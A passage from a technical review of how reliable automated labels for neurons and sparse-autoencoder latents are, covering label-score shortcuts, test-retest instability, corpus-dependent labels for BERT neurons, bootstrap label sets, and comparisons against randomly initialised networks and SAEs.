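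A label about placing a book in a desk caddy scored 0.97, but a shuffled label still scored 0.92 for the same latent, because other latents active in the same task have similar descriptions. Rogers and colleagues call labels like the first accurate but not specific. Another latent scored 0.42 with its own label and about 0.95 with a different latent's label. With 24 clips per label, each score is uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way, so Rogers and colleagues treat the method as validated on average and the individual labels as hypotheses.

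Shuffling won't detect a label that is merely too broad, because such a label scores much higher than a random one. The precision tests in the previous section are still necessary.

### Scores that change when the test is repeated

Even without shortcuts, a score is useful only if repeating the test gives roughly the same result. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for SAE latents in two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with around 250 latents in most experiments. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

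- the corpus (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the random draw of ten examples from a latent's 100 most activating texts
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label, using three paraphrases that keep the meaning

They scored each version by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high if the latent's strongest activations fall on texts that clearly express the label.

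To measure agreement, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent).

Suppose the latents' scores differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.2, and repeating the test moves a single latent's score with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, and the ICC is 0.8. If repeating the test moved the score by 0.4 instead, the ICC would be 0.2, and a latent's score would depend mostly on which run one happened to look at. van der Ben and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as good and below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus:

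| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely depend on how the label is phrased, which is reassuring. Fuzzing scores do. But a new draw of examples leaves almost no agreement in the simulation scores. (An estimate can fall slightly below zero when the latents don't differ consistently at all.)

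For one Pythia latent, the explainer wrote the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in three of the five draws. The simulation scores for those three were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the label was the same, the difference must come from the test. Researchers therefore can't tell whether scores are stable by checking whether the labels are similar.

An average over many latents can hide this kind of instability, because some scores rise while others fall. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, although the ICC was only 0.18. The ICC was low partly because the test is coarse. Each latent is scored on yes-or-no answers for ten firing and ten non-firing texts, so its score moves in steps of 0.05. The latents' scores had a standard deviation of about that size, so most latents differed by only one or two answers. The low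 ICC for detection means that 20 texts are too few to tell these latents apart, and it doesn't imply that their scores swing widely.

For simulation, even the average score varied between draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus. Picking texts at random for well over a hundred latents should have evened out such differences, so something common to all the latents in a draw probably shifted their scores together. The ICC used for the draws counts a common shift as instability in each latent, which makes the individual scores look noisier than they are. The prompt printed in the paper also specifies one number per text instead of one per token, so each correlation is computed from fewer points than in the original method.

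The ranking of the latents also changed from draw to draw, which a shift common to all of them wouldn't cause. On average, the ten latents with the highest simulation scores in one draw included less than one of the top ten from another, about what chance would give. Choosing the best-explained latents from a single run for closer study is therefore largely choosing at random.

Low agreement between corpora may reflect a latent's specialization in content that is rare in one of them. One Pythia latent got a label about products and services on general web text, with a simulation score of 0.81, and a label about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, with a score of 0.44. An encyclopedia contains few product descriptions, so this latent may have little to respond to there. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that explanation for some latents. But the top-scoring latents also failed to match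 between the two collections of general web text, where specialization is a much less plausible reason.

They conclude that published scores often can't show that one type of autoencoder is easier to interpret than another. The type accounted for 3% or less of the variance in seven of their eight combinations of model and score, and 15% in the other. They compared only three types and used the same scorer throughout. Changing the scorer may matter less. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training autoencoders, scores from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, though two models from one company may well make similar mistakes.

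### Auditing a published score

van der Ben and colleagues ask every paper that reports such scores to state five things:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or the overlap between top-scoring lists

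The list leaves out the scorer and the construction of the test items, which are what Chen's results depend on. Combining the two studies gives a short procedure for checking a score that somebody else has published:

1. Find out how the researchers built the test items, including where they cut the texts, how they placed any marks, and whether the explainer saw any of the texts.
2. Recompute some activations and compare them with the published ones. When Chen left out the special token that marks the start of a text, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values. Adding the token raised it to 0.98.
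3. Score the same items with a few rules that ignore the label, based on position, number of marks, order and length. If one of them matches the published score, rebuild the items before going further.
4. Score the items again with shuffled labels, taking some from units that respond to similar things.
5. Keep the label fixed and repeat the test on at least five new sets of texts. Then let the explainer write new labels and repeat it again. The first set of repeats measures noise in the test, and the second adds the noise from the explainer.
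6. If a decision depends on one label, use more texts. For a label with a true balanced accuracy of 0.8, a test on 20 texts has a standard error of about 0.09, and it takes 400 texts to bring this down to 0.02.
7. If the score is low, read the activating texts before blaming the label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give people three explainers' labels and three kinds of score for each latent, and have them decide whether the explainers missed a pattern or the latent has none. Agreement between explainers helps with this, but Kim and colleagues warn that it can also reflect a shared bias.

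## Repeating the labelling on other data

Researchers can write a label from one half of a text collection and test it on the other half. But both halves have the same subjects and style, so a label that describes the collection better than it describes the unit can pass. To detect such a label, researchers need to label the unit again using a different collection and compare the two labels. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) were the first to show clearly, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that the two labels can have nothing in common.

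### One neuron, three labels

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 768 neurons in its final layer, and researchers often use their activations as a summary of a whole sentence. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked questions from the website Quora by the activation of neuron 221, the top examples were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. For the same neuron, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the top sentences from online novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

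To find out how common this was, the researchers used four corpora with 624,712 sentences: the Quora questions (164,246), the Wikipedia passages (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and the novels (198,085). Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and looked for a property the sentences in each set shared. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a direction with random weights, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

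| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in top examples were also stronger. On average they covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 in the random sets that had a pattern. Nobody trained BERT to use the random directions for anything, yet they had themes as often as the neurons did, so a theme in the top ten is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. (The next section takes up such comparisons in general.)

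Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. A neuron with a single meaning should have one.

With only 25 neuron sets, the true figure behind the 80% could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, still well above the figure for random sentences. The average of 2.5 is less certain. The sets are split across the corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6), so at most five neurons can have a set from every corpus in the table, and the average may rest on very few neurons. It also depends on how the researchers grouped the patterns. If "population statistics" in one corpus and "mathematics" in another both come from sentences full of numbers, someone else might count them as one pattern.

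The setting also differs from most current labelling, which uses activations on individual tokens, often from middle layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and thought the same thing happened there, but they left token-level activations to future work.

### Why each corpus has its own theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from using its 768 activation values. The Quora questions that are most extreme in some direction therefore need not resemble the most extreme sentences in the novels.

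For each neuron, the researchers also compared the range of the top ten activations between each pair of corpora. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all of one corpus's top ten activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other corpus. Two labels written from such lists are based on different levels of activation, so they could differ even if the neuron behaved the same way in every corpus.

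Different regions explain why the themes differ, but they don't explain why themes appear at all. The researchers point out that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at any extreme tend to be similar to each other. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in a country may share a dialect, even though "north" doesn't mean that dialect.

They tested this by measuring how similar each top sentence was to the other top sentences and to its own ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the two sets of similarities have similar distributions, the top ten are roughly one neighbourhood. The overlap between the distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004). When each corpus was tested separately, the difference was significant for the Quora questions and the novels but not for the two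 Wikipedia corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from neighbouring sentences. The result supports the view that neighbours contribute, but with overlaps this small it's hard to say that neighbours are the main cause.

A few unusual sentences also recur across many neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons responded most strongly to nested quotation marks. The song questions at the top of neuron 221's list have them too, so its apparent response to songs may partly be a response to odd punctuation. Outliers can't fully explain the changing themes, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of questions.

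The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators differed widely, finding between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. Imagined patterns probably account for some of the themes in random sentences, but they can't explain why the same annotators, who didn't know which sets were random, found patterns so much more often in top examples.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

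Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more sentences about, say, mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the trend holds only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A **local concept** is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

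Only a global concept justifies an unqualified label. To look for trends, the researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal parts, and counted how often a given token occurred in each part. They did this for every neuron and for the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in each corpus. If the order of the five counts were random, they would rise or fall steadily in 2 out of 120 cases, or 1.7%. They did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, depending on the corpus. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased.

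Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora, which the researchers take as evidence that many directions are meaningful only within one dataset. This low figure probably exaggerates how many directions are like that. A token that occurs 100 times averages only 20 occurrences per part, so chance can easily put two neighbouring counts in the wrong order and hide a weak but real trend.

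The 1.9% is good evidence that some global directions exist. More than 80% of these pairs rose in all four corpora or fell in all four, compared with the one in eight expected if the trends' directions were independent across corpora. The tokens with the most consistent trends were a quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "was". Some of these trends may reflect sentence length, because longer sentences contain more of every common word, but length would also be a global property.

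The evidence for local concepts, the overlap measurement above, is less direct because sentences about a global concept can also be neighbours. The researchers rule out a global concept only for directions whose theme changes from one corpus to another.

A neuron can follow a global direction even if its top examples don't show it. Sentences usually involve several concepts, so the top ten may share something more noticeable than the concept the neuron tracks. If a direction combines ten concepts, each of the top ten sentences might illustrate a different one, and the reader would see no pattern. Looking for trends across the whole activation range, as was done with the token counts, avoids both problems.

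### Wrong labels and narrow labels

When two corpora give different labels, neither label has to be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Dog" gets an overlap score of 0.67 and "pet" gets 1. If we remove the cat, "dog" also scores 1. It is then accurate for the remaining five pictures, but would be wrong if someone applied it to pictures of cats.

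Neuron 221 could be like this, with one broad property behind all three themes. It could also respond to several unrelated things, with each corpus supplying examples of one of them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to this kind of subtle polysemanticity. Or the label "song titles" could be wrong, because it describes a theme of the sentences that happen to lie at that edge of the Quora data. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the problem to looking only at top activations, which ignores precision.

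A precision test would separate these possibilities. It would compare neuron 221's activations on many sentences about the meaning of songs, taken from all the corpora, with its activations on questions of similar length and punctuation about other subjects. If the song sentences activate the neuron more strongly in every corpus, the label is right but incomplete. If they do so only among Quora questions, the label is right for those questions. If the other questions activate it just as strongly, the label is wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't run this test, so their study shows that labels depend on the corpus but doesn't show how many are false.

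Neuron labels also depend on the dataset in image models. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Network Dissection to a scene classifier using two sets of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, and also checked whether neurons had multiple meanings. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other neurons received closely related labels, such as "plant" and "potted-plant".

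If neuron 239 responded to both pool tables and horses, both concepts should score above the method's threshold of 0.04. For most neurons whose labels differed between datasets, the concept from the other dataset scored below that threshold. The supplement counts 69 neurons with different labels, and only 7 of them responded strongly to both concepts, so neurons that respond to more than one concept explain few of the disagreements.

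Many of the labels were weak to begin with. For example, the label "pool-table" for neuron 239 had an overlap score of only 0.069 out of 1. The datasets also differ in content. Dogs are in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images, and a concept that is rare in a dataset is unlikely to become the best match. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the ones the model was trained on. This makes the labels relevant to that kind of image, but they don't show how the unit behaves on unfamiliar inputs, where a safety monitor may be needed most.

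### Neurons that predict a particular token

Some neurons may escape the problem. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied "next-token neurons", which push the model towards a particular next word. They find them from the model's weights by computing, for each neuron,

score = the largest value of w · e over all tokens,

where w is the neuron's list of output weights and e is the list of numbers that represents a token. A neuron with a high score for "go" makes "go" more likely whenever it fires.

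Neo and colleagues argue that they may avoid the BERT illusion because next-token neurons should behave consistently in any context and because their texts come from the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources. In the 50 cases they report, the top examples always came from more than one of the Pile's component datasets, with a median of four.

The first reason is sound for labels about output, because computing the score doesn't require a corpus, so changing the corpus can't change the label. But these labels describe what the neuron promotes, and most neuron labels describe what activates it. The paper's examples show that the two can differ. One neuron predicts the word "number", and its top examples include both chart positions ("peaked at number one") and phone or passport numbers. Someone who labelled it from music journalism might well write "chart rankings", someone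 working from official forms might write "identification numbers", and both would have fallen for the illusion.

The second reason is weaker. A mixed corpus makes it less likely that all the top examples share one narrow source, but Neo and colleagues didn't label the neurons separately on each component and compare the results. Their main experiment instead examined which attention heads (the parts of the model that carry information between tokens) activate these neurons, and in which contexts. GPT-4's explanations of the heads scored 0.575 on average in GPT-2 Large, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. They also looked only at the strongest activations, and they acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

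The reply is also limited in scope. The researchers selected 200 of the more than 180,000 neurons in GPT-2 Large. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that only 1% to 5% of neurons recur in models trained from different random starting points. Those neurons are often interpretable, and some predict or suppress particular words. The study doesn't estimate how many next-token neurons there are, but it suggests that neurons with such clear roles are a small minority.

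### Labelling on several corpora

A researcher can repeat the labelling as follows:

1. Choose several corpora that differ in subject and style, including one that resembles the texts on which the label will be used.
2. Rank each corpus separately and write a label for each without looking at the others. Keep the activation values, so that weak top examples are recognisable as weak.
3. Test every label for recall and precision on unused texts from every corpus.
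4. If one label works everywhere, keep it. If a broader label covers the separate ones, test that on new texts. Otherwise, record each label together with the corpus and activation level at which it holds.
5. Repeat the labelling on different samples from a single corpus, to see how much the labels change without any change of corpus.

The last step matters because labels vary for other reasons. Besides the unstable scores described in the previous section, van der Ben and colleagues measured how similar the labels for the same latent were after each change, where 1 means identical:

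| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Draw of examples from one corpus | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Wording only | 0.942 | 0.949 |

Changing the corpus altered the labels slightly more than changing the explainer did. Labels from different corpora disagreed more than labels from two samples of the same corpus, but the difference was fairly small. This is mildly reassuring about SAE latents, but similarity scores of this kind are often high even for unrelated phrases, so without the score between labels of different latents, we can't tell whether 0.84 means good agreement or very little. Testing each label on the other corpora, as in step 3, is more informative than comparing the wording.

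Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents show more clearly than BERT neurons when a corpus doesn't test a label. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so every corpus has a top ten, however weak. An SAE latent may not activate at all on a corpus. Of the 258 Pythia latents that fired in at least one of the study's four corpora, 190 fired in all of them. For the other 68, at least one corpus had no activating text in the 10,000 fragments sampled, so the label is untested there.

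### Resampling, and what it leaves out

For methods that choose from a fixed list, Yan and colleagues offer a way to report several candidate concepts when the data don't clearly favour one. It uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique for estimating how much a result would vary with another sample:

1. Draw as many images as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement. Some images appear more than once, and about 37% are left out.
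2. Run the labelling method on this resampled dataset and record the winning concept.
3. Do this 100 times.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

At most five runs fall outside the set, so any concept that wins six or more runs must be in it. If each run were independent and had even a 20% chance of picking the right concept, the chance that the right concept would win five or fewer runs is about 1 in 50,000.

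Yan and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by assuming that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some amount Δ. The larger Δ is, the smaller the probability p that a single run picks the wrong concept. They set the margin of error described in the section on multiple comparisons equal to Δ/2 and solve for p.

The guarantee is less useful than it sounds. For the rare concepts in that section's ImageNet example, with a list of 20,000 words and AUROC as the score, p = 0.05 requires the right concept to score 0.74 higher than its nearest rival. Even p = 0.8 requires a lead of 0.66, and few real concepts have one that large. The final formula also differs between the main text and the appendix. More seriously, the proof treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images. If a wrong concept happens to score best on those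 images, it will score best in most of the runs too.

As a measure of stability, the method works without the guarantee. These are the results for three image classifiers. "Top label" is the average share of runs won by the most frequent concept, and "set size" is the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs:

| Classifier | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: set size | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: set size |
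|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

On ResNet-50, about a third of CLIP-Dissect's runs and a fifth of Network Dissection's gave something other than the usual label. Readers can't see this variation when a paper prints one label per neuron. Some of it is harmless, because the label can switch between near-synonyms on the list. Neither method is steadier on every network, and a steady label can still be wrong. The check also takes little extra computing time. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time, because the network has to process each image only once.

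Resampling can't replace a second corpus, because a resampled set of Quora questions still contains only Quora questions. "Song titles" might be the top label for neuron 221 in all 100 runs, and we still wouldn't know what the neuron does on Wikipedia. The bootstrap estimates how the label would vary across other samples of the same kind of text. Support for a claim about English text in general depends on how many kinds of text were used, not how many sentences each contained, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had at most four kinds.

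Researchers can also test a neuron on newly written inputs instead of existing corpora. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) starts from a neuron's top examples and removes the words that don't affect the activation. It then uses BERT to generate replacements for the important words and measures how the neuron responds to each. This shows whether a neuron that fires on one phrase also fires on similar phrases, though the new texts remain close to the originals.

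*From Input to Output* (2026) moves further from the stored examples by placing candidate tokens in short template sentences and recording which ones activate an SAE latent. For one latent, the strongest activation came from "endforeach", a keyword in the programming language PHP. None of the examples Neuronpedia stores for that latent contain this token, so an explainer working from them would have had no reason to mention it. A short template can't reveal a response that depends on a long passage, so this method can only supplement evidence from real texts.

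## Comparing with randomized baselines

A label that holds up on several kinds of text is probably a good description of when a unit fires. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that the network learned the concept in training, or that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) discovered it. Neither conclusion follows if the same labelling procedure works equally well on a network that has learned nothing. To check, researchers can randomize one part of the set-up, repeat the whole procedure on this randomized baseline, and compare the results.

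### What each baseline rules out

The part that researchers randomize determines which rival explanation they can rule out:

| Randomized part | Rival explanation | Claim supported if the real unit does better |
|---|---|---|
| The texts (random ones instead of the top ten) | Any ten texts have something in common | The unit picks out similar texts |
| The direction (random weights on a layer's neurons) | Any direction in the layer has a theme | This unit has a special role |
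| The network's weights | The theme comes from the text and the network's design | Training produced the theme |
| Part of the SAE | Any large set of directions would do | Training the SAE found something |

A unit can beat one random baseline and not another. BERT's neurons, for example, easily beat a baseline of random texts but did no better than random directions. A paper that reports beating "a random baseline" therefore needs to specify which one.

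Baselines also work for free-text labels, where the statistical corrections don't. This is because an explainer that labels the baseline units from the same prompt has the same choice of phrases as it has for the original units. The comparison is fair only if every step matches. A researcher who presents the best 20 labels from 10,000 units should compare them with the best 20 from 10,000 baseline units, because average baseline labels would be too easy to beat.

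*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests finer-grained variants. Randomizing a single block of layers tests whether training that block matters. A checkpoint from partway through training can show when a feature appears. Rotating a layer's activations preserves every distance and angle between texts but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons, so it tests whether the individual neurons matter.

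### The Monte Carlo test

Suppose a researcher labels 100 units in a trained network, and the labels have an average score of 0.80. The researcher then repeats the procedure on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of baseline runs at least as good) / (B + 1).

With B = 20 random networks, p is 1/21 (0.048) if none reaches 0.80 and 2/21 (0.095) if one does. A trained network therefore has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. With 100 random networks, it still passes if up to four match or beat it, since 5/101 is 0.0495.

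If training makes no difference to the score, the trained network is like one more random network, equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1/21. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. Without it, beating all 20 baselines would give a p-value of zero, which 20 runs can't justify. The test is valid for any B and doesn't assume normally distributed scores.

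With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so the test is impractical for checking thousands of labels one at a time. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 units at the 0.05 level would require at least 199,999 random networks. The test is better suited to claims about averages, such as "labels for this network are better on average than labels for random ones". A single random network contains thousands of units, and their scores show what range to expect, but they can't replace separate networks because any quirk of that one network affects them all.

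The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. A trained network that scores 0.801 passes if all 20 baselines score 0.800, so researchers should report the gap as well.

### Labels for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights baseline to SAE labels. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

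- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step-0:** the model as it was before training started.
- **Re-randomized, including embeddings:** every weight replaced by a random number, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained weights in the same matrix.
- **Re-randomized, excluding embeddings:** the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model) and the matrix that produces the output left in place.
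- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurs, so that "dog" never looks the same twice.

Matching the mean and variance is a sensible precaution, because a difference between the trained and Step-0 models could otherwise come from scale alone. Training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

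Each SAE used 32 latents per token and was trained on 100 million tokens, mostly web text. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance.

Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomized versions narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, their scores overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. A high average score is therefore not evidence that training produced what the labels describe.

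Heap and colleagues used delphi, the scoring software in which Chen found that the position of the marks gives away the answer. A scorer that relied on this shortcut should have done well on the noise control too, but five of the control's latents, from the first few layers of Pythia-6.9b, scored only between 0.46 and 0.57, so the scorer probably didn't use it.

### Latents that respond to a single token

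Heap and colleagues expected the two kinds of network to contain different features even where the scores agreed. To test this, they measured how far each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased from early to late layers. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and didn't increase with depth.

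The paper prints the scores of individual latents from Pythia-6.9b, two from every fourth layer. These are the averages for the trained and Step-0 versions, with eight latents in each group:

| Layers | AUROC, trained | AUROC, Step-0 | Entropy, trained | Entropy, Step-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 16 to 28 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Eight latents are too few to decide which network has the better AUROC. The difference in entropy is much clearer. In layers 16 to 28, the lowest entropy for any trained latent is 0.41, and the highest for any Step-0 latent is 0.14.

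In layer 24 of a re-randomized model, one latent fires only on the word "vegetables". Its label mentions that word, and the latent scores 0.96. In layer 28 of the Step-0 model, a latent labeled "The token 'old' indicating age" scores 0.97. Its examples include "44-year-old" and "age-old", but also the name Bartholdy and the trade fair Euromold, so the latent responds to the letters "old", and the explainer added the idea of age.

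The trained model has a different kind of latent. One in layer 16, labeled as relating to death, mourning and memorials, has an entropy of 0.54 and a score of 0.87. Another in layer 20, labeled as relating to parts of surnames, has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. All five of its printed examples name an actor (Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie three times, Olivia Colman), so the label may be too broad, but the latent clearly isn't tied to one token.

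High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents something abstract, because the noise control's latents also have high entropy. They respond to no token in particular, and their labels score at chance. A latent with both high entropy and a high score is better evidence of something learned, and none of the 16 printed Step-0 latents has both.

Some labels for the random networks score well even though they are plainly wrong. One latent responds to the letters "cou" in "couple" and in French words such as "découvrir". Its label is "Polite expressions of gratitude", and it scores 0.95. Another responds to the end of the name Ethel. Its label describes an organization or a place where people gather, and it scores 0.94. One possible reason is that a scorer shown several texts together can detect that the marks keep falling on the same letters, whatever the label is. That would raise the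 scores of single-token latents, and so would help the random networks most. Scoring these latents with shuffled labels would test this explanation.

### How structure survives random weights

It may seem odd that a random network has any latents worth naming. Heap and colleagues offer an explanation based on superposition. Suppose an activation vector is

x = Dz + noise,

where z is a list that is mostly zeros, recording which few things are present in the input, and each column of D is the direction for one of those things. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

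Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the list z unchanged, so an SAE can still look for z. In text, z could most simply record which token is present. Any one token is rare, and it has a fixed embedding in every version except the noise control.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which this argument doesn't cover. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues passed word embeddings through a random two-layer network and found that an SAE could represent the output more sparsely than the input. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

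### Two cases where training made a difference

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and their label scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from one with random weights. The SAE for the random model had many single-token features, such as "span" and "nature". Its other features fired on arbitrary-looking parts of recognizable material such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them.

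The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found many single-token latents in random networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models. The gap may close in larger models because their SAEs are larger. Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 latents for every neuron in the layer, or 32,768 for Pythia-70m and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9b. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the smaller SAE can't give every token its own latent. Many of its latents have to cover mixtures of tokens, which are hard to label if the network is random. The larger SAE has enough latents to give every token several. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents become more specific and easier to label as SAEs grow, but they didn't test this separately.

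In the other case, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that had learned from records of chess games, and found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in models with random weights. Heap and colleagues think language is different because a rare word usually has a specific meaning, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, also depends on where the other pieces are, so a model can't recognize one from a single move. The random-weights baseline is probably hardest to beat when a single token identifies the concept, and easier to beat when the concept depends on context.

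### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A label for an SAE latent depends on two rounds of training, first of the model and then of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model as it was and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, whose weights determine when each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

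- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and stay fixed, and the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and stay fixed, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. These are the headline results:

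| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Match between single latents and known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precision of targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these measures don't show that an SAE has learned a meaningful set of features. That seems right, although the label scores come from a single run, so we can't tell whether the 0.03 gap is real.

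It is less clear that random SAEs are as good as trained ones, because the restricted versions still learn a lot. A label describes when a latent fires, and training still shapes this through the encoder when the decoder is frozen. A latent can therefore learn to fire on a sensible set of texts even though its output direction is random.

The soft-frozen version has more freedom than the limit of 0.8 suggests. A direction that keeps this similarity to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can set u to any direction at right angles to r. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. If 73,728 directions were instead spread evenly at random over the layer's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues single out the soft-frozen version as matching the label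 scores of ordinary SAEs. It is also the only one of the three in which training can change both the encoder weights and the decoder.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels because each of its latents responds to a randomly chosen direction. The activations still come from a trained model, so good labels for these latents would resemble the themes that annotators found in BERT's random directions. Such labels would be evidence against a special role for the SAE's latents, but not evidence that the model had learned nothing.

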